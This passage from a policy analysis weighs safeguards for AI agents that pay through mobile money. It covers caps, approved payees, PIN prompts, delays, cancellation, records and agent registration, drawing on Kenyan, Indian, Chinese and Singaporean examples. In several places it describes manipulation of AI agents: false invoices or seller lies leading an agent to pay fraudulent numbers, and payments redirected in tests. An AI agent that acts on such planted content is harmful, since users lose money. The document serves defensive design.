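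A mass failure would at least be easy to see, because thousands of AI agents would suddenly pay the same few accounts. Under M-PESA's daily limit, the fraudster would need at least 600 accounts to move 300 million shillings in a day. If the operator let a new account receive only 50,000 shillings from AI agents on its first day, the fraudster would need at least 6,000. A genuine new shop might also reach this first-day limit and have to ask for a review.

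The Reserve Bank of India has suggested something similar for bank accounts. One option in its discussion paper *Exploring safeguards in digital payments to curb frauds* (2026) is to cap what an account can receive at about 2.5 million rupees a year unless the bank has checked the customer further.

AI companies could also release a new model to 1% of users first. A flaw in it could then cost at most 3 million shillings on the first day.

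### Approved payees, name checks and delays

A list of approved payees would have stopped Wanjiku's AI agent from paying the false merchant number, and would have blocked the redirected purchases in the AP2 tests. The operator should keep the list and require the user's PIN to add a payee. Otherwise, a message that led the AI agent to pay a new number could also lead it to approve that number first.

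The list can't stop a dishonest seller who is already on it. It also blocks honest payments when a supplier changes numbers, and the user has to approve every new shop.

M-PESA's check of the recipient's name places almost no burden on users. For AI payments, ordinary software should compare the registered name with one the user has saved, because an AI model might accept a false explanation for a mismatch. This comparison would catch typing errors and careless fraudsters but miss lookalike names, and it would raise false alarms about shops registered in their owners' names.

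Indian banks already use two-factor approval and name look-ups, yet reported payment frauds rose from 260,000 in 2021 to 2.8 million in 2025, and their value rose from 5.5 billion rupees to 229 billion (about $2.4 billion). The number of payments also grew, so these figures don't prove that the checks are useless. According to the Reserve Bank of India, account takeovers are now negligible, and in most frauds fraudsters deceive the customer into approving the payment.

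The central bank therefore proposed that the payer's bank wait an hour before making any transfer above 10,000 rupees (about $105), during which the payer could cancel. Singapore's banks must already impose a cooling-off period of at least 12 hours after some risky actions, such as a first transfer to a new payee. In the UK, payment providers can hold a suspicious payment for up to 72 hours.

India's threshold would miss most fraud in mobile money. Frauds above 10,000 rupees account for about 98.5% of the reported value but only 45% of the cases. If those shares held in 2025, the other 1.5 million cases cost victims about 2,200 rupees each, or $23, which is close to the average mobile money transaction. Wanjiku's payment of 8,400 shillings (about $65) would also fall below the threshold. The proposal also exempts merchant payments and recurring mandates, which a shopping AI agent would mostly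 use.

The Reserve Bank of India argues that a delay breaks the psychological pressure a fraudster puts on a victim. This reasoning doesn't apply to an AI agent, which would still treat a false invoice as genuine an hour later. The delay helps only if the operator tells the user about the payment and the user checks it in time. If Wanjiku took three hours to notice, a one-hour delay would not protect her money, but a 12-hour delay would.

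A 12-hour delay for new payees would suit suppliers' invoices but not taxi fares. The Indian proposal lets customers exempt a payment or a payee from the delay, and the central bank acknowledges that fraudsters may talk victims into doing so. An AI agent should not be able to grant such exemptions.

### PIN approval above a threshold

An operator could let an AI agent make small payments without approval and send the user a payment prompt for larger ones. The prompt works on basic phones, and it would give Wanjiku a chance to notice an unfamiliar name. It would not reveal that a seller had falsely claimed that a cheaper product was out of stock.

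A threshold for each payment is easy to avoid. If it were 1,000 shillings, a fraudster could collect 8,550 shillings by sending nine bills for 950 each. The operator can prevent this by applying the threshold to the total paid since the last PIN entry, so that the second bill triggers a prompt.

Davidovic and Tourpe recommend human approval for high-value or high-risk payments, but they don't consider it sufficient when many failures happen close together. They also point out that waiting for approval can disrupt other payments that depend on the delayed one. A shopkeeper whose AI agent needs her PIN to pay the wholesaler may miss the delivery if she is away from her phone.

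### Cancellation, records and request limits

A user with a basic phone should be able to open the text menu, see every mandate and stop one or all of them. The Indian discussion paper includes a one-click "kill switch" that would freeze all of a customer's digital payments, according to Deccan Chronicle's *RBI Proposes 1-hour Delay For High Value Digital Transactions To Curb Fraud*. Someone whose only account is M-PESA would then be unable to pay for bus fares or food, so a switch that stopped only AI agents would do less harm.

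The operator could let anyone holding the phone suspend an AI agent but require the PIN to restart it. A user who had forgotten the PIN could still stop a loss. On a shared phone, a relative might suspend the school fee payment by mistake, but a late payment is usually easier to fix than a stolen one. Customers who have lost their phones would need a telephone line, with a separate identity check, to suspend the agent. Suspending the agent can't recover money already sent, so even an attentive user would be too late if a fraudster took the whole weekly cap in the first minute.

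Good records can help the user recover a loss, though they don't prevent it. The operator should keep the mandate, the recipient's registered name and the AI agent's identity. The AI company should keep what the agent read before paying, so that a user could prove a seller had lied about a cheaper product.

Those logs could contain private messages and details of other purchases. The AI company could store the logs and send the operator only a digital fingerprint of them. In a dispute, the user could release the logs, and the fingerprint would show whether anybody had changed them.

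Request limits, such as the limits on status checks that followed India's 2025 outage, protect the payment system. Only the company running the payment rail can enforce them on everyone, and users may have to wait to learn whether their rent has gone through. A limit on the number of payments can also reduce the losses from a program stuck in a loop. With a maximum of three payments a day, a faulty program that kept taking 500 shillings could take at most 1,500 a day.

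### "Know your agent" schemes

Banks must verify their customers' identities under "know your customer" rules. Payment companies are now developing "know your agent" checks for AI agents. Zhuoqun Bian of Ant Digital Technologies, part of the Chinese payment group Ant, put the questions this way: "Who's the agent? Who does it belong to? Who authorized it?" (Gordon, *'Know your agent'*, 2026).

In September 2026, Ant International, a global payments company, began working with Mastercard and Visa on common principles for AI agents. The plan would link each agent to a validated person or organisation, certify it against security and behaviour requirements, and monitor its transactions (Ant International, 2026). The Straits Times (2026) reported in *Visa, Mastercard and Ant International team up on AI agent trust framework* that each company would keep its own approval process and risk checks.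 In *Ant International, Visa, and Mastercard Agree on Agent Identity Standard*, Vaughn (2026) criticises the plan for having no specifications, governance or timeline.

The companies have made more progress in separate pilots, mostly with businesses. *Know-Your-Agent Testing Targets Agentic Payment Fraud* (Daly, 2026) describes a live pilot in which AI agents pay approved invoices. Billtrust, which handles suppliers' invoices, uses a Visa protocol to recognise the buyer's AI agent, and a second company, BILL, completes the payment.

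In another test, an AI agent at the South Korean card company Hyundai Card managed a euro account at Kinexys, JPMorgan's blockchain unit. It could request a currency exchange under a signed mandate. Kinexys's own AI agent checked the request, then carried it out, refused it or passed it to a person. Neither project appears to have published fraud or error rates, and both involved companies with far more resources than a typical M-PESA customer.

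Consumer wallets are further behind. Visa (2026) announced a trial with Bank of China (Hong Kong) that would connect an AI agent in the bank's payment app to a restaurant platform and a phone company. The trial will run in a controlled test environment. Ant International has designed a protocol for mobile wallets with a trust rating that determines how much an AI agent may do alone, according to FX News Group's *Ant International introduces open-sourced Agentic Mobile Protocol*.

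A trust rating could be misleading after a model update or when a fraudster finds a new trick. An AI agent that has made thousands of good payments might still accept the next false invoice, and so might every other copy with the same rating.

Registration would still let an operator block a faulty AI agent for everyone at once. It could also prevent false alarms about legitimate AI agents, such as one that makes a purchase from a cloud server at 3 am, an example Lev Brodsky of the payment company FinteqHub gave Daly. The main drawback may be the burden on small developers. An expensive certification process could end Gabriel Mahia's free M-PESA connector, and its users might then give their PINs to unregistered software.

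### Guidance from China and Singapore, and the IMF proposals

On 24 August 2026, the Payment and Clearing Association of China issued a convention on payments by AI agents. Caixin's *China Pioneers ‘Know Your Agent’ Rules for AI Payments* (2026) describes it as the country's first industry guidelines on the subject. China's central bank supervises the association, whose members include banks and all the major licensed payment companies.

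Members of China's payment and clearing association must develop "know your agent" checks, set clear limits on what an AI agent may do, use transaction limits, verify what the user intended and agree with users who is liable. Licensed companies have to run the core steps, such as managing accounts and settling payments, according to Yicai Global's *China's Payment, Clearing Association Issues Pact to Prevent Risks From Agentic Payments* (2026). The payment provider is primarily responsible for the safety of users' money. That would help Wanjiku more than a rule that sent her to a foreign AI company, though it doesn't guarantee a refund.

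The Payment & Clearing Association of China's convention on agent payments requires members to notify the association, test the service and prepare fallback methods before launching AI agents that start payments on their own. Members must also give users an easy way to switch AI payments off (吴, *中国支付清算协会发布《智能体支付应用自律公约》*, 2026). The convention is industry self-regulation, and it is too new for there to be evidence on whether members follow it. Alipay, Ant's payment app, had processed more than 300 million AI payments by the end of June, but 新华网 reports that people still give the final approval for most AI payments worldwide. The Alipay figure is therefore weak evidence about the safety of payments that nobody approves.

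Singapore's central bank published a framework in July 2026, developed with eight financial companies, for checking an AI agent's identity, permissions and risk limits before it pays (PYMNTS, *Your Bank’s AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip*). It also covers the records companies should keep to investigate mistakes. The framework is not regulatory guidance, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026).

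Davidovic and Tourpe propose many of the same measures in their IMF note. Besides human approval and rule-bound authorisation, they suggest that payment networks build registers with identity checks and reputation scores, add spending controls and write dispute rules for AI payments. Regulators would monitor unusual behaviour, keep activity logs and let companies test AI payments under supervision. They offer these as options for discussion, so the note is better evidence of what specialists consider sensible than of what works.

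| Control | What companies or researchers have tried | What remains untested or unpublished |
|---|---|---|
| Spending caps | WeChat's AI card, Indian pilots and a replay of AP2 test results | Losses among mobile money users |
| Approved payees | A replay of AP2 test results | Live AI payments |
| Name checks and PINs | Everyday use by M-PESA customers | How often people catch an AI agent's mistakes |
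| Delays for new payees | Use by banks in Singapore | Effect on small AI payments |
| Request limits | UPI's limits since 2025 | Number of status checks before and after |
| Registration | Business pilots | Fraud rates and consumer use |
| Cancellation from a basic phone | Menus for other services | Speed and success in stopping an AI agent |
| Records for disputes | Signed records in AP2's software | Use in a real mobile money dispute |

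### Convenience, basic phones and shared handsets

The main objection to these controls is that they remove the reason for having an AI agent. A user who has to approve every seller and type a PIN for every purchase might as well do the shopping herself. Alipay+'s *Future-proofing wallets for agentic commerce* promotes the opposite approach, in which AI agents pay in the background without manual confirmation for every small transaction.

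Suppose an AI agent makes 20 payments a month of 300 shillings each. With light controls, the user sets a cap of 2,000 shillings a week and doesn't approve individual payments. With strict controls, she enters a PIN for each payment, which takes about ten seconds. Assume, generously, that she then catches every fraud.

| | Light controls | Strict controls |
|---|---|---|
| PIN entries a year | A few, to set or change the mandate | 240 |
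| Time spent on them | A minute or so | 40 minutes |
| Average yearly loss if one payment in 2,000 is fraudulent | 36 shillings | 0 |
| Average yearly loss if one payment in 100 is fraudulent | 720 shillings | 0 |
| Most she could lose in one week | 2,000 shillings | 0 |

At the lower fraud rate, strict controls save less than one shilling for each minute of her time. At the higher rate, they save about 18 shillings, which many people would consider worthwhile. Real users would also approve some fraudulent payments.

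Light controls therefore seem reasonable for small payments to payees the user already knows. Payments to new payees and overdrafts should require a PIN. The operator would still need a way to stop a mass failure, because 100,000 users with a cap of 2,000 shillings each could lose 200 million in a day. The cap should also depend on what the user can afford, since 2,000 shillings may be a week's food for one family and a minor expense for another.

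Fingerprint checks and app-only cancellation exclude people with basic phones, but caps, payee lists and PIN prompts can all work through text menus. Controls that apply only to AI agents also let customers keep paying by hand. The greater danger is that an operator can't tell which payments come from AI agents and so imposes the same delays on everyone.

Safeguards are harder to apply on shared handsets. A PIN prompt may arrive while someone else has the phone and expire before the account holder sees it, and a text alert might reveal a private purchase to a relative. For these users, a small mandate for known shops could work better than a prompt for every payment, with a printed list of transactions available on request. The Chinese convention calls for companies to keep human service and other ways to pay for people with different levels of digital skill (吴, *如何给AI支付立规矩？*, 2026).

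Involving a trusted person could also help. The Reserve Bank of India has proposed that customers aged 70 or over, and those with disabilities, have a trusted person approve transfers above 50,000 rupees. That person might be unavailable or abuse the power to block payments. In Ireland, banks can contact a trusted person when they suspect fraud, but that person can't make decisions about the account. The Irish version would probably suit shared handsets better, because the alert could go to a different phone without giving its owner control of the money.

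### Matching safeguards to failures

Some of the failures need controls unrelated to AI agents' permissions. Caps and PINs would not stop a cash agent from overcharging or two AI sellers from keeping prices high.

| Failure | Most useful safeguard | Who must run it | What could still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overdraft fraud with falsely registered SIM cards | Identity checks and monitoring of links between accounts | Operator and lenders | Stolen details of real people |
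| Overcharging by cash agents | Published prices and a number for complaints | Operator | Cash overcharges that nobody reports |
| An AI agent pays a false merchant number | Approved payees and a name check | Operator | A dishonest payee already on the list |
| An AI agent buys a dearer product because of a lie | A price cap and a record of what it read | Operator and AI company | Overpayment below the cap |
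| Scammers persuade people to send money | Delays for new payees and holds on disputed money | Operator | Victims who trust the scammer for weeks |
| AI sellers keep prices high | Price monitoring | Competition regulator | High prices that break no law |
| Status checks overload the system | Request limits | Company running the payment rail | Overload from genuine payments |
| A household keeps borrowing to pay bills | No overdraft for AI agents | Operator | Missed bills |
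| One flaw affects thousands of users | Caps, gradual updates and a register that allows a mass block | Operator and AI company | AI agents using customers' PINs |
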